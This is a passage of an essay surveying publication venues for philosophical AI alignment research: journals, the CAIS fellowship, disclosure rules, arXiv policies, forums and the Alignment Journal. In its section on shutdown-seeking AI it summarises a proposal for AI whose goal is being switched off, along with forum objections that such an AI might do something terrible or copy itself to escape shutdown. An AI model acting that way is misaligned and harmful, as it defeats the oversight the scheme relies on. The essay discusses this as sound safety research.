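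Journals on technology and computing include *Minds and Machines*, *Philosophy & Technology* and *AI & Society*. They suit authors who want readers already familiar with AI, and they can publish short pieces. "Is Alignment Unsafe?" by Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, published in *Philosophy & Technology* in 2024, is four pages long according to PhilArchive, an online archive of philosophy papers. The scope of these journals is wider than philosophy or wider than AI, which was the main reason Guido Löhr and Vincent Müller gave for starting a new journal, *Philosophy of AI*.

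Philosophy of AI's *About the Journal* gives two further reasons. The founders thought the subject needed an open-access journal that charges authors nothing, and they wanted decisions fast enough for a quickly changing field. They promise to avoid unjustified desk rejections and to publish how many papers they accept and reject. In an editorial for the first volume, Löhr described the aim as a "clear disciplinary home" for the philosophy of AI, which universities had already begun to support with professorships and research centres.

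The volume opens with a paper by Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne on the ways humanity might survive advanced AI, followed by four replies and the authors' response. At least one contributor has published on the subject in both kinds of venue. Rory Švarc wrote one of the replies and co-wrote the paper on concepts of alignment that ICML accepted in 2026. As Löhr describes them, the articles are conceptual and could have appeared in an ordinary philosophy journal. A machine-learning researcher who published there would find readers, but would probably get little credit from a computer science department.

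The *Journal of Mathematical Philosophy* opened for submissions in August 2026 and is free for authors. LMU Munich's *Journal of Mathematical Philosophy now accepts submissions* (2026) lists decision theory, formal epistemology and the philosophy of AI among its subjects. Some of the journal's policies will be familiar to machine-learning researchers. Accepted papers must use LaTeX, the standard typesetting system in their field, and authors may post preprints. Of all these journals, it may be the best fit for a theorem about agents' preferences with a philosophical conclusion.

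Philosophers can also submit to *Oxford Studies in Philosophy of AI and Computing*, an annual volume with its own conference in Washington, DC. Its executive editor is Seth Lazar, who also co-chairs the NeurIPS position track. In Weinberg (2026), *New: Oxford Studies in Philosophy of AI and Computing*, Lazar says that outside logic and philosophy of mind, philosophers of AI have often worked on the margins of the discipline, without a community around them. A new journal or series can provide that community quickly, but it takes longer to gain standing because committees have no record of what it accepts or how its articles have held up.

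### The Center for AI Safety's fellowship

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit founded by the machine-learning researcher Dan Hendrycks, instead brought alignment research into journals that philosophers already respected. CAIS explains in *About Us* that the concepts of AI safety were still imprecise and that philosophers were well placed to clarify them. In 2023 it set up a fellowship for doctoral students, postdocs and professors of philosophy. According to *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship 2023*, it hoped both to produce research and to promote and incentivize such work among academic philosophers generally.

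Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, gave $1,433,000 in total for the fellowship, a workshop on adversarial robustness and prizes for competitions at NeurIPS 2022. The fellows heard from philosophers such as Peter Railton and Hilary Greaves and from machine-learning researchers such as Rohin Shah and Jacob Steinhardt. They also received $50,000 to run a workshop that connected technical and conceptual researchers, and posted drafts online for comment.

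CAIS reported eighteen original papers as "soon to be published". By October 2023 its news page listed nine drafts and four journal articles: one in BJPS, one in the generalist journal *Inquiry* and two in *AI & Society*. In the BJPS article, Jacqueline Harding examines what it takes for a language model to represent something, which is close to the question of when a probe has found a belief.

The fellows contributed most to academic credit through a special issue of *Philosophical Studies* on AI safety, which Kirk-Giannini and Hendrycks edited. Submissions closed on 1 November 2023 and the issue is dated 1 July 2025, although journals often post articles online before the issue date. The Dutch national library's Digitale Bibliotheek lists 22 articles in the issue. Four of the nine drafts appear in the issue, some under new titles: Goldstein's on AI systems that seek their own shutdown,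 J. Dmitri Gallow's on whether agents with different goals would pursue the same means, William D'Alessandro's on AI that follows strict moral rules, and Elliott Thornley's on the difficulty of building agents that let people switch them off.

Only seven of the 22 first authors also appear in CAIS's list of the fellowship's work. The topics and conclusions vary widely. David Thorstad argues against the hypothesis that AI will rapidly improve itself far beyond human ability. Herman Cappelen's *AI safety: a climb to Armageddon?* (2025) presents an argument that some safety measures may increase the risk of catastrophe. The editors evidently did not require contributors to share CAIS's outlook.

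The issue also includes Levinstein and Herrmann's critique of truth probes, "Still no lie detector for language models". A paper that combines philosophy with experiments can therefore earn full certification from a leading generalist philosophy journal. Marks and Tegmark had already built new datasets in response to the critique by the time the issue appeared, so the certification came too late to affect the research, but it still gave Levinstein and Herrmann academic credit.

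The fellowship tested whether alignment work can earn credit in philosophy, and it succeeded in the narrow sense that the work was published. It gives weaker evidence about how such papers fare without help. A special issue reserves space for a subject and has guest editors who want papers on it, whereas an unsolicited paper competes with papers from all areas of philosophy for a few places. Kirk-Giannini also co-wrote an article in the issue, *What Is AI Safety?*, with Harding. Guest editors often contribute to their own issues, but a sceptical committee might ask who handled the review. *Philosophical Studies* has continued to take special issues on related subjects, including one on superintelligent robots, which Gordon (2025) announced in *Special Issue Superintelligent Robots*.

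Machine-learning researchers have also published in philosophy journals. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), by Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll and colleagues, argues against treating alignment as satisfying human preferences and proposes aligning AI systems with standards suited to their social roles. Zhi-Xuan and Carroll both came from machine learning. The article runs to 51 pages, the longest in its issue, and no machine-learning conference would have printed it at that length. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues thank the anonymous reviewers for detailed suggestions on both technical and conceptual points, so this journal, at least, found people who could comment on both.

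### The letter on industry ties

Many people who do hybrid work are employed by AI companies, consult for them or rely on them for access to models. The Week's *Why AI firms are turning to philosophers* names Amanda Askell at Anthropic and Iason Gabriel and Henry Shevlin at Google DeepMind. Gabriel also has an article in the *Philosophical Studies* issue. In July 2026 two philosophers of science, Cailin O'Connor and Craig Callender, published an open letter asking all philosophy journals to require authors to disclose such ties.

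Leiter Reports' *An open letter calling for disclosures of conflicts of interest in publications* (2026) reproduces the list of conflicts. Financial conflicts include employment, consultancy, grants and investments in relevant companies. Non-financial ones include current or former affiliations, unpaid consulting, free access to data or models, and close personal relationships with employees. A philosopher who ran experiments on a model with free credits from its developer would have to disclose the credits, even if they had never taken money from an AI company.

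O'Connor and Callender, in *Time for Philosophy's COI Policies to Grow Up*, compare the risk to the tobacco industry's influence on science. A company can skew research without paying anyone to reach a false conclusion, by funding people who already work on convenient questions, such as how social media users spread misinformation, and not funding research on the platforms themselves. O'Connor told *Science* that contact between industry and philosophy had grown greatly in five years (quoted in UC Irvine's *Philosophers call for their journals to require conflict of interest disclosures*, 2026). The letter had more than 200 signatures by 12 July, according to *China Science Daily* (2026). O'Connor and Callender also want journals to give authors a standard checklist, publish the answers with each article, add disclosures to old articles, and correct or retract articles where necessary if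 authors fail to disclose.

Few of the philosophers who replied objected to disclosure itself. Daniel Greco, who does contract work for an AI company, was happy for readers to know but worried that journals might later refuse to review work with industry connections. Callender answered that the letter asked only for transparency, though he thought cutting ties was sometimes right, as with tobacco and public health. Patrick Lin signed the letter but feared that reporting could become a burden, for example if authors had to trace who paid for every conference trip. O'Connor replied that such policies usually do cover paid travel.

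Kumar made the most sustained criticism. He accepted the core proposal, because readers who can check an argument still cannot see which questions an author avoided or which objections got only a few sentences. He objected to extending it to personal relationships, to adding disclosures to old articles and to retracting articles for lacking a disclosure. He also argued that philosophers already have a strong incentive to criticise AI, since journals and funders reward people who find problems with it, and that a few industry-funded enthusiasts make the literature more balanced. Callender replied that a small amount of funded work can have a large effect, as a handful of scientists had in the climate change debate.

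Callender answers the point about numbers, but Kumar's claim about incentives matters more for academic credit. If journals favour papers that criticise AI, alignment researchers who describe dangers have an advantage over philosophers who defend the technology. Kumar offers no acceptance rates to support the claim, and published articles alone cannot show it, because philosophers may submit more critical papers.

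Disclosure could also weaken anonymous review. So few philosophers work at AI companies that a line such as "the author is employed by Google DeepMind" would narrow an alignment paper's possible authors to a handful of people. A managing editor could withhold the disclosure form from editors and referees until they had decided on the paper, then add the disclosure to the published article. The managing editor of the *Journal of Philosophy*, where even the editors do not know who wrote a paper, said the journal would consider the letter before reopening to submissions.

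## Preprints and forum posts

Authors who do not want to wait a year for a journal can post a paper online within days, as a preprint or on a forum. Whether that helps them depends on what they need from publication, which can provide readers, criticism, certification and a public date that establishes *priority* (who had the idea first). A journal eventually provides all four, although the criticism usually comes from one or two referees and nobody else sees it.

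arXiv is the main preprint server for machine-learning researchers, and PhilArchive does a similar job for philosophers. LessWrong is a public forum about reasoning, with a great deal of discussion of AI. The Alignment Forum is a smaller site for alignment research, and everything on it also appears on LessWrong.

| | Public date | Readers | Criticism | Certification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | yes | machine-learning researchers | occasional comment papers | none, though moderators screen papers |
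| PhilArchive | yes | philosophers | none on the site | none |
| LessWrong | yes | alignment researchers and interested amateurs | public comments, often within a day | none, though readers vote |
| Alignment Forum | yes | alignment researchers | public comments | none, though members choose what appears |

An author can get some credit without certification. Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, said that in computer science and AI a complete paper on arXiv can itself be a "status-conferring accomplishment" (quoted in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026)). A machine-learning researcher who cannot post there therefore loses a possible source of credit as well as a dated record of the work.

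### arXiv's rule on position papers

Since October 2025, arXiv has considered review articles and position papers in its computer science category only after a journal or conference has accepted them through peer review. Authors must send proof, and papers without it "will be likely to be rejected", according to arXiv's announcement, *Attention Authors*, as quoted by 404 Media. arXiv added that review at a conference workshop is generally not rigorous enough to count.

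arXiv's stated reason was that language models had made it fast and easy to write papers without new results. arXiv, whose moderators are volunteers, was receiving hundreds of review articles a month, many little more than annotated bibliographies. These complaints are mostly about review articles. There was less evidence against position papers at the time, but the NeurIPS chairs' trouble with AI-written position papers in 2026 suggests that arXiv was right to worry.

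The Decoder reports that the rule was not technically new, because arXiv had never officially accepted either kind of paper, though moderators had let some in at their discretion. The rule does not affect ordinary research papers, including those on the social effects of technology. Other arXiv categories may adopt the same practice if they see a similar surge in submissions. 404 Media at first reported that the rule covered every computer science paper still under review, and later corrected its story.

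How much this hurts conceptual work on alignment depends on how moderators define a position paper. 404 Media describes it as the academic equivalent of an opinion piece. By that definition, Levinstein and Herrmann's critique of truth probes would not count, because it reports tests, and neither would a proof about when an agent resists being switched off. A paper that argues only that belief has to guide behaviour is harder to classify, because a computer scientist might not see the new result that a philosopher would. arXiv's *Policies for specific content types* also lists proposals for future research among the content arXiv typically refuses, and conceptual papers often end with one.

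Authors who write for a conference's position track have the least room to argue that their paper is something else, since the conference itself calls it a position paper. Williams and colleagues, for example, would today probably need an acceptance before they could post theirs in arXiv's computer science category. They would wait months for a decision, and the NeurIPS track rejects most submissions.

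Other archives can provide a public date. The Stanford Digital Repository responded to the rule by inviting Stanford authors to deposit position papers there and immediately receive a DOI, a permanent identifier. But few interpretability researchers look for new work in a university repository, so losing readers is a bigger problem than losing the public date.

Philosophers who object to a particular paper may be able to post a comment on arXiv, which accepts comments on papers it already hosts and doesn't require them to be complete articles. The paper's authors may post a reply. Each critic is allowed one comment per paper and must add later points by revising it. Moderators apply their usual criteria, so an objection to one probing experiment has a better chance of being accepted than a general complaint about the field.

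### Endorsement, bans and the philosophy archives

Until January 2026, a first-time author needed only an email address from a reputable institution to post on arXiv. Since 21 January, anyone who has not posted in a section before has needed an endorsement from an established arXiv author in the same field (Jones 2026). The astronomer Ralph Wijers told Jones that the change was a response to fraudulent submissions.

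Endorsers do not have to check whether the paper is correct, but they should know the author or have seen the paper, and should refuse anyone who does not know the basic facts of the field. A philosopher of mind with ten journal articles may thus need a computer scientist to endorse them.

Joint work makes endorsement easier to get. According to *Math Endorsement*, mathematics authors may get automatic endorsement if they have an institutional address and have claimed a paper that a co-author submitted. If the computer science section uses the same criteria, a philosopher who has written one paper with a machine-learning researcher could then post alone.

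In May 2026 arXiv announced one-year bans for authors who plainly had not checked text that a language model wrote for them. Invented references and stray remarks from the chatbot both count as proof. After the ban, arXiv will take any of that author's papers only if a reputable peer-reviewed venue has accepted it, a condition that already applies to position papers. Richardson doubted that arXiv had the staff to judge thousands of cases and hear the appeals.

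PhilArchive is much more open than arXiv. Its *Content Policy and Code of Conduct* allows all types of work, including cross-disciplinary work, as long as it is "of professional quality", and mentions neither peer review nor endorsement. PhilArchive's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that authors submit by clicking a button and that software picks papers for the front page using automatic indicators of quality. An author can immediately post a conceptual alignment paper that arXiv has turned away. The paper then has a public record of when it was posted and a chance of reaching philosophers, but the people who train models are unlikely to come across it.

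Other archives that might suit hybrid work have tightened their rules. Since autumn 2025, PhilSci-Archive, which philosophers of science run, has accepted submissions only from academics, graduate students, authors who already have work there, and people endorsed by one of those authors. Its managers blame a sharp rise in junk submissions since language models became easy to use. SocArXiv, an archive for social scientists, temporarily refused most papers about AI, including theories about its future, unless a peer-reviewed journal had accepted them. Cohen (2026) explains that the pause was meant to relieve moderators while they wrote a policy.

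### How forum readers review a paper

On LessWrong, readers comment on a post and vote it up or down, and the votes of well-regarded users count for more. Popular posts stay visible longer. Moderators also *curate* a few posts, recommending them to the whole site. No editor assigns reviewers, so a post may get comments from several experts in an afternoon or from no one.

The moderators turn away many new users' posts on AI because they cannot read them all thoroughly. In one of their rejection notices, they recommend writing something short that concentrates on the strongest argument rather than a long, comprehensive essay, and they acknowledge that academic norms are different. A philosopher who pastes in a journal manuscript is therefore going against their advice.

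The Alignment Forum is harder to post on. Outsiders have to post on LessWrong and hope that a member or moderator promotes the post. One user thought this would put off researchers who had never heard of the rationality community behind LessWrong. When Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein posted a draft on the Alignment Forum during their fellowship at the Center for AI Safety, they noted that someone had helped them post it.

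That draft was part of the fellows' series *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship Midpoint Deliverables*. Another draft in the series drew a good deal of comment.

### The dispute over shutdown-seeking AI

In *Shutdown-Seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson proposed building AI systems whose only final goal is to be shut down. People would block a system from reaching that goal until it had done something useful, for example by keeping the shutdown button in a safe with a cryptographic lock. If the system learned to hack, it would open the safe and shut itself down, so the goal would also work as a tripwire for dangerous abilities.

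The draft was online by 31 May 2023, and another LessWrong post linked to it the next day. Some comments were as searching as a good referee's report. Several readers pointed out that the quickest way for an AI to get shut down may be to do something terrible. Gwern, a well-known pseudonymous writer on AI, asked what "shut down" would mean for a program that runs many copies of a model and can write and train new ones. Goldstein suggested that, for one type of agent, it could mean no longer adding to its stored memories. Gwern replied that such an agent could still act and copy itself to other machines.

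The argument about novelty went less well. One reader thought someone had proposed the idea before but was not sure who was first. Gwern agreed, adding "as their citations indicate", and saw nothing particularly new or good in this version. Goldstein answered that the main earlier source, a 2015 paper by Nate Soares and colleagues, had considered shutdown-seeking agents only briefly before dismissing them, and asked for other work that proposed them. Gwern replied, "No, I haven't bothered to track the idea because it's not useful."

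Kirk-Giannini called this "an epistemic train wreck". He said that when he referees a paper that looks derivative, he considers it his job to find a specific published work with the same theory, and he does not make the criticism if he cannot find one. He does not count private conversations, because other researchers cannot consult them. Even an idea already published somewhere obscure may deserve a new paper that people can cite.

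The regulars also had a case, since people had already written about agents that want to be shut down. One regular remembered the idea coming up repeatedly over about ten years, mostly in comment threads and under many different names, which made it hard to find again. Gwern said he keeps careful references only for some subjects and prioritizes good ideas. The draft itself cites a 2016 paper by Jarryd Martin, Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter, which links shutdown-seeking behaviour to systematically negative rewards.

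That does not show that anyone had proposed the whole scheme, with shutdown as the sole goal and an obstacle that also serves as a tripwire. The closest match in the thread was another LessWrong post, "Mr. Meeseeks as an AI capability tripwire", which a commenter mentioned as further discussion of the idea. That post was too recent to support the claim that the idea had been around for years. Goldstein's question was fair, and he had the stronger case on this point, because a commenter who calls an idea old should be able to say where it appeared or withdraw the charge.

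Kirk-Giannini was not a neutral judge, though. He was a fellow in the same programme, wrote papers with Goldstein, and later co-edited the journal issue in which the paper appeared. Under his standard, which counts only published work, a community can discuss and reject an idea for a decade and see the credit go to the first person who writes it up properly. But if people's memories of earlier discussions count, a newcomer cannot check in advance whether an idea is new or contest the verdict afterwards. This especially affects philosophers, most of whom were not reading the forums ten years ago.

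Goldstein and Robinson (2024) published the paper in *Philosophical Studies* about a year after posting the draft. Later work on the shutdown problem cites it alongside Martin, Everitt and Hutter, so the idea now has a citable record, which nobody in the thread could produce.

### The case for posting and the case against

The best reason to post on a forum is that the author can make the argument in whatever form suits it. A post can be any length and, unlike a position paper, does not have to recommend anything. *Academic AI Safety Journal*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes the argument that founding a journal would let academics stop "shoehorning" safety work into venues meant for something else. Forum authors already have that freedom. They also quickly reach people who can act on the argument. Speed matters because an objection to an experiment, for example, is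 most useful while the experimenter can still change it.

Criticism on a forum can also be better than a journal's. A philosophy journal might have sent Goldstein and Robinson's paper to two decision theorists, who might not have asked what happens when a program copies itself. Forum comments are public, so later readers can judge whether an objection was good, which they cannot do with a confidential report.

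However, nobody is responsible for the quality of review on a forum. A journal editor can ask a referee to support a charge of unoriginality or can disregard it, but on a forum the charge stays at the top of the page, and its influence depends partly on who made it. Regular readers share many assumptions, so they may scrutinise unfamiliar ideas more closely than familiar ones. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion, less groupthink was another argument for a journal, though one participant dismissed the hope of better peer review as "a mirage". Posting a draft under the author's name also makes anonymous review at a journal harder, since a referee who searches for the title will find the author.

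Forum posts are unsuited to earning academic credit because they don't certify the quality of the work. Two hundred votes may show that alignment researchers liked an argument, but members of a philosophy department have no reason to know what the votes mean. Posting first and submitting to a journal later avoids most of this problem. Goldstein and Robinson did this, and got criticism in days and certification within about a year. The approach works best for people who are able to go on to submit to a journal, which a researcher at a company may see no reason to do.

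### Joe Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* is a long argument that reached a wide audience without being published in a journal. Joe Carlsmith, who trained as a philosopher, wrote it for Open Philanthropy and posted a draft in 2021. He divided the case for catastrophe by 2070 into six claims. The first is that people will be able to build AI systems that plan strategically, and the last is that humanity's loss of power to them would be an existential catastrophe. He estimated the probability of each claim, assuming the earlier ones were true, and multiplied the six to get about 5 per cent. He later raised the total to more than 10 per cent.

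The format made disagreement easy to locate, because a critic could accept five of the probabilities and dispute the sixth. Carlsmith published reviews by philosophers and alignment researchers, including David Thorstad, a sceptic about these risks. Many of the reviewers gave their own probabilities. Few journal articles receive this much expert criticism, and almost none receive it publicly.

Carlsmith put the report on arXiv in 2022, where a moderator today might well class it as a position paper and ask for proof of acceptance. When Goldstein and Robinson cited it in their 2023 draft, they had to list it as a "manuscript". Oxford University Press published a shorter version in the 2025 collection *Essays on Longtermism*, which gave the work formal certification. Carlsmith worked at Open Philanthropy in the meantime and then moved to Anthropic, so his career did not depend on a publication.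 A philosopher on the academic job market would have had to apply with an unpublished manuscript for those four years.

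## The Alignment Journal

Jess Riedel of NTT Research and Dan MacKinlay, formerly of Australia's national science agency, announced the Alignment Journal in 2026 and run it as managing editors. They complain that forums lack "legible certification" and that no existing venue is the natural home for alignment research. The founders want authors to get expert criticism and certification quickly and from one place. Carlsmith's report, for example, had public reviews from experts about four years before a publisher certified it. Philanthropic funds cover the journal's first year, and the founders plan to charge neither authors nor readers.

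If both fields came to respect the journal, it would no longer be true that hybrid work has no shared venue.

### Why the founders chose a journal

The founders find fault with each of the existing routes:

- Traditional journals are slow, expensive and conservative, and often lack familiarity with the alignment literature.
- Machine-learning conferences favour short-term gains in capability over long-term understanding, and their reviewers are rushed and weakly motivated.
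- Workshops filter papers poorly, cost a lot to attend and give authors no formal publication to use in their careers.
- Forums and preprint servers spread work fast, but only the most popular pieces get deep expert review, and universities rarely reward the experts who provide it.

The criticism of conferences is a little harsh now that NeurIPS has a position paper track that accepts arguments from reasoning. The criticism of journals is fairer, because although *Philosophical Studies* found capable referees for its AI safety issue, the issue is dated twenty months after submissions closed.

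Although machine-learning researchers mostly publish at conferences, the founders chose a journal because they wanted to publish continuously instead of making authors wait for a yearly deadline, and they thought organising an event would distract them from reviewing. A conference can also draw its reviewers from the people who submit papers, but the founders wanted many reviewers from neighbouring disciplines, who would not be in that pool. They accept that deadlines make people work faster, but think they can get the same effect by paying reviewers for speed and setting periodic deadlines for awards. Riedel told a reader that the eventual goal was to publish papers about a month after submission.

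### Claims that outlast a particular model

According to its scope statement, the Alignment Journal asks for claims whose significance "survives the deletion of any particular model, dataset, or benchmark". A theorem or a conceptual argument "precise enough to be wrong" can meet this test. The journal welcomes experiments if they test or support such a claim.

Levinstein and Herrmann's critique of truth probes would pass in part. Their finding that certain probes generalised badly matters less once researchers stop using those probes, but their argument that a belief has to guide behaviour would still matter. That argument is also precise enough that a critic could refute it by describing a state that everyone would call a belief but that doesn't guide behaviour.

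The editors will reject some papers without review, including interpretability results that lack a formal claim about what they can establish. Someone who has built a new truth probe must therefore say what its success would prove, as well as report that it works. A philosopher can help with that claim, although "formal" may turn out to mean mathematical. The editors will also reject agenda and position essays that lack a strong technical or conceptual contribution. Williams and colleagues' case for philosophy in interpretability would be at some risk under this rule.

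The journal lists moral philosophy (including metaethics), decision theory and social choice theory as welcome topics. It lists the ethics and governance of AI among the topics its editors are currently unlikely to review. Whether a paper on whose values a model should follow is in scope therefore depends on its approach. A theorem about combining people's conflicting preferences fits, as does an argument about whether there are moral facts for a model to learn. An argument that a company has no right to choose the values of a chatbot used by millions of people probably does not, and would fit better at FAccT. Philosophy of mind is on neither list, but cognitive science is among the unlikely topics, so an author writing about belief in language models would be wise to email the editors first.

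When the journal was announced, it was unclear whether it would publish philosophy. A LessWrong reader asked the founders whether they would take very abstract, speculative philosophy, even if the ideas were not yet clear to their own author. Riedel replied that the journal could review a field well only if it had a good editor for that field. Riedel also thought it risky for a new technical journal to publish in fields with less objective criteria, because "even a slight perception of softness could hurt us in the beginning." Riedel thought separate mathematical, empirical and philosophical sections might reduce the risk but would be hard to get right in a young journal. Still, Riedel saw no point in a journal that excluded the work that mattered, and invited readers to compile a list of exemplary philosophy papers.

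The worry about softness is reasonable because the founders need mathematicians to trust the journal. But it pushes philosophers towards theorems and formal frameworks, which are only part of what they can contribute. The founders were more relaxed a year earlier in the comments on *Proceedings of ILIAD*, a 2025 post about a smaller publishing experiment, where they were willing to have a worthwhile paper reviewed imperfectly if nobody would review it otherwise.

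### The acceptance criteria

Papers that get past the editors have to meet three criteria:

- **Correctness:** readers should be able to believe the claims. Proofs and arguments must be sound, and serious caveats must be prominent, in the abstract if necessary.
- **Insight:** the paper must advance a principled understanding of intelligent systems. A better benchmark score is not usually enough.
- **Value:** for at least some alignment researchers, the paper should be the most valuable thing they could read now.

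Judging papers on correctness could be a problem for philosophers. In philosophy, a sound argument is valid and has true premises, but referees often recommend papers whose premises they doubt. The founders' plans allow this, since reviewers can recommend a paper without endorsing it.

The criterion of insight is easier to meet than a philosophy journal's usual standard, because the editors do not strictly require novelty and will accept work that translates or synthesises existing ideas. A philosopher could submit a paper explaining to alignment researchers what a century of writing about belief implies for probes, even though a generalist philosophy journal might reject it as familiar. The dispute over shutdown-seeking AI would also have mattered less here, because a careful account of an idea that had circulated only in comment threads could qualify. However, a paper that interests other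 philosophers but changes nothing for alignment researchers would fail the criterion of value.

### What reviewers write and what they earn

Each accepted paper appears with a second abstract, written by one of its reviewers. The founders first called this a *reviewer abstract* and now call it a *review summary*. It covers the paper's contents, strengths, weaknesses and relation to earlier work, and helps readers decide whether to read the paper. The reviewer can sign it or stay anonymous. Authors do not have to agree with it, but they can withdraw the paper if they cannot accept the wording and the editor cannot find a compromise.

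The Alignment Journal's founders expected to pay roughly $500 to $2,000 for a review. In their example formula, a reviewer earns $100 plus $20 for each page, excluding appendices. An excellent review doubles that amount. Reviewers also get $100 for each week they beat a four-week deadline, and $300 for writing the reviewer abstract. For a 20-page paper, the formula works out as follows:

| | Standard review in three weeks | Excellent review in two weeks, with abstract |
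|---|---|---|
| Base pay: $100 + (20 × $20) | $500 | $500 |
| Doubling for an excellent review | – | $500 |
| Early delivery | $100 | $200 |
| Reviewer abstract | – | $300 |
| **Total** | **$600** | **$1,500** |

The founders consider an average of about $3,000 a paper reasonable because they estimate that a typical American research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce. They concede that paying by the page could lead editors trying to save money to prefer short papers, but think this may be appropriate because long papers take longer to review. This would affect philosophers most. A standard review of a 50-page manuscript would cost $1,100 before any bonus, more than twice as much as a review of a 20-page one.

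The founders also list several ways payment could backfire. Reviewers may argue with editors over what counts as excellent, editors may favour their friends, and academics may suspect that researchers are just pocketing philanthropic money. Most employees of the UK's AI Security Institute cannot accept the fee, which would probably rule out paying Cooney and Africa, who tested lie detectors there. The founders would let such reviewers direct the money to a charity, but admit this is a much weaker incentive.

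Once a submission passes the editors' first check, the Alignment Journal posts its title and abstract on its website and invites anyone to volunteer as a reviewer. The editors then judge each volunteer's expertise. This could help with hybrid papers, since the editor may not know of a philosopher who understands probing experiments. The journal's founders are also building a tool that uses language models to suggest reviewers from other fields, according to their post on adapting to AI. A poor suggestion does little harm because the editor can ignore it.

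If a paper disappears from the public list and is never published, people can infer that the editors rejected it or the authors withdrew it. Machine-learning researchers are used to public rejections at some conferences, but philosophers are not, and a junior philosopher may not want a hiring committee to find a rejection.

The Alignment Journal also requires authors to post a preprint under their own names before they submit. The preprint can be on arXiv, PhilPapers (the philosophy index that includes PhilArchive) or one of three other servers, so authors can still submit a conceptual paper that arXiv has refused. But reviewers will know who wrote each paper, and philosophers generally think anonymous review protects authors without famous names or employers. The founders think preprints and AI tools have made hiding authors' identities hopeless.

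Publication in the journal is archival, so co-authors from different fields still have to choose one venue. An author can submit a substantially extended version of a workshop or conference paper, but adding only background and references would not be enough. A philosopher could, for example, present a four-page paper at ICML and then develop it into an article for the journal.

### The trial at ODYSSEY

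The founders tested some of these ideas at ILIAD, a conference series on alignment research. The first proceedings, from a 2024 conference with about 120 participants, contained nine papers and took more than eight months. The organisers randomly assigned each submitting author two papers to review, often outside their expertise. *Proceedings of ILIAD* calls the delay "silly" and sets a target of two months for the next round.

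That non-archival round accompanied ODYSSEY, the 2025 conference. The organisers promised reviewers $200 for a useful review, $400 for an excellent one, and another $100 for the reviewer abstract. This came to about $850 a paper, with an average of 2.5 reviews each. Authors and reviewers had very few arguments over the abstracts, contrary to the organisers' fears. First reports arrived promptly, but replies after the conference were slow. When the Alignment Journal's founders described the trial, they had not yet paid or surveyed the reviewers, and they could not separate the effect of the promised money from that of the conference deadline.

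One reviewer was Daniel Herrmann, the philosopher who, with Levinstein, had criticised truth probes. Herrmann wrote the reviewer abstract for a paper by Abram Demski on updateless decision theory, which tells an agent to follow the policy it would have chosen before observing anything. Demski asked when such an agent would want to rewrite itself to decide differently. The paper defines a "fair" decision problem, roughly one that can penalise an agent only for its pattern of decisions. It proves that in certain fair problems the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself, provided it trusts that it will follow its own advice.

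Herrmann explains that the definition of fairness may matter more than the theorems, because if decision theorists agreed on a definition, they could compare rival theories without assuming the answer. Herrmann also warns that the proofs rest on strong assumptions and may disappoint readers who hope for new mathematics, and notes that the paper's way of distinguishing copies of an agent suits updateless theories better than their rivals. A committee member who knew no decision theory could learn more about the paper from this abstract than from the name of any journal. But the founders chose it as one of three examples to advertise the idea, so a typical abstract may be less useful.

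### One philosopher among eight senior editors

The Alignment Journal has eight senior editors: Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Vanessa Kosoy, Jan Kulveit, Seth Lazar, Daniel Murfet, Tim Rudner, Andrew Saxe and Benjamin Van Roy. Lazar is the only trained philosopher among them, and there are none among the seven advisers. Riedel holds that a journal needs a good editor in each field it reviews. By that standard, the board covers moral and political philosophy but is thin on philosophy of mind and epistemology. Senior editors can recruit others to handle individual papers, so they could bring in more philosophers without changing the board. But the whole board currently settles disputed cases by consensus, so seven people from other fields would help decide whether to accept a contested philosophy paper.

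Lazar's standing in both machine learning and philosophy helps philosophers, but one person now has a say at the Alignment Journal, the NeurIPS position track and *Oxford Studies*, three of the venues most open to them.

The editors first invited selected papers and planned to open submissions to everyone in October 2026. They did so on 22 October, when MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced the opening in a LessWrong post, *The Alignment Journal*. At that time, the journal's homepage listed no published papers and four under review, two of which had no reviewers yet. One of the four gives conditions under which a panel of possibly misaligned AI reviewers can safely approve another agent's actions. Another is about when an AI system that pursues an imperfect version of human values would cause a catastrophe. A third extends a proof that any sufficiently general agent must contain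 a model of its environment, and the fourth reviews the weaknesses of methods for controlling superintelligent AI.

The third paper comes closest to the question about belief, because a philosopher could ask whether the agent's internal model amounts to a set of beliefs, but a mathematician can check the theorem without answering that. None of the four papers is clearly hybrid work, though four are too few to show what the editors will accept.

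A philosophy committee would have reasons to hesitate over an article in the journal, which has no record of published papers, has only one philosopher among its senior editors, and lets reviewers know the authors' names. The founders have also considered a modest threshold for acceptance, with awards for the best papers, whereas philosophers usually take a very low acceptance rate as a sign of quality. A computer science committee might recognise more of the people involved, since Hadfield-Menell teaches at MIT, Van Roy teaches at Stanford, and one of the advisers, Jacob Tsimerman, won a Fields Medal in 2026. However, the journal is new, and conferences count for more than journals in computer science.

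The founders' connections may also affect how outsiders see the journal. One reader thought the announcement assumed the outlook of LessWrong and might make other academics feel it was not meant for them. Riedel said this was just how the founders tended to talk, and promised more conventional wording. Another reader asked what would happen if an AI company offered money, hoping to make tests of AI capabilities more prestigious. Riedel thought the risk of bias outweighed the benefit of such money, but was willing to consider donations from individual employees. Van Roy leads a team at Google DeepMind and Tsimerman works on safety at OpenAI, so philosophers who signed O'Connor and Callender's letter might want the editors, as well as authors, to disclose their industry ties.

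## How reviewers from each field judge the same argument

An editor at the Alignment Journal can ask a mathematician and a philosopher to review the same paper. Most other venues send a hybrid paper to reviewers from one field, whose standards come from other kinds of work. The second premise of the argument from missing credit is that these reviewers rate hybrid work lower. The best test would be to send the same manuscripts to reviewers in both fields, but nobody appears to have done this with alignment papers.

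### What reviewers look for

ICML expects "original research and novel results" in its main track, which usually means a new method, dataset, theorem or measurement. Reviewers ask about baselines, repeated runs and data not used in training. Position papers need "clear reasoning and evidence where appropriate", and have to show that the position matters and discuss the literature behind it.

Philosophy journals tend to publish less guidance for referees than machine learning venues do and rely on referees' own judgment, so the table's philosophy entries are more approximate.

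| | Machine-learning reviewer | Philosophy referee |
|---|---|---|
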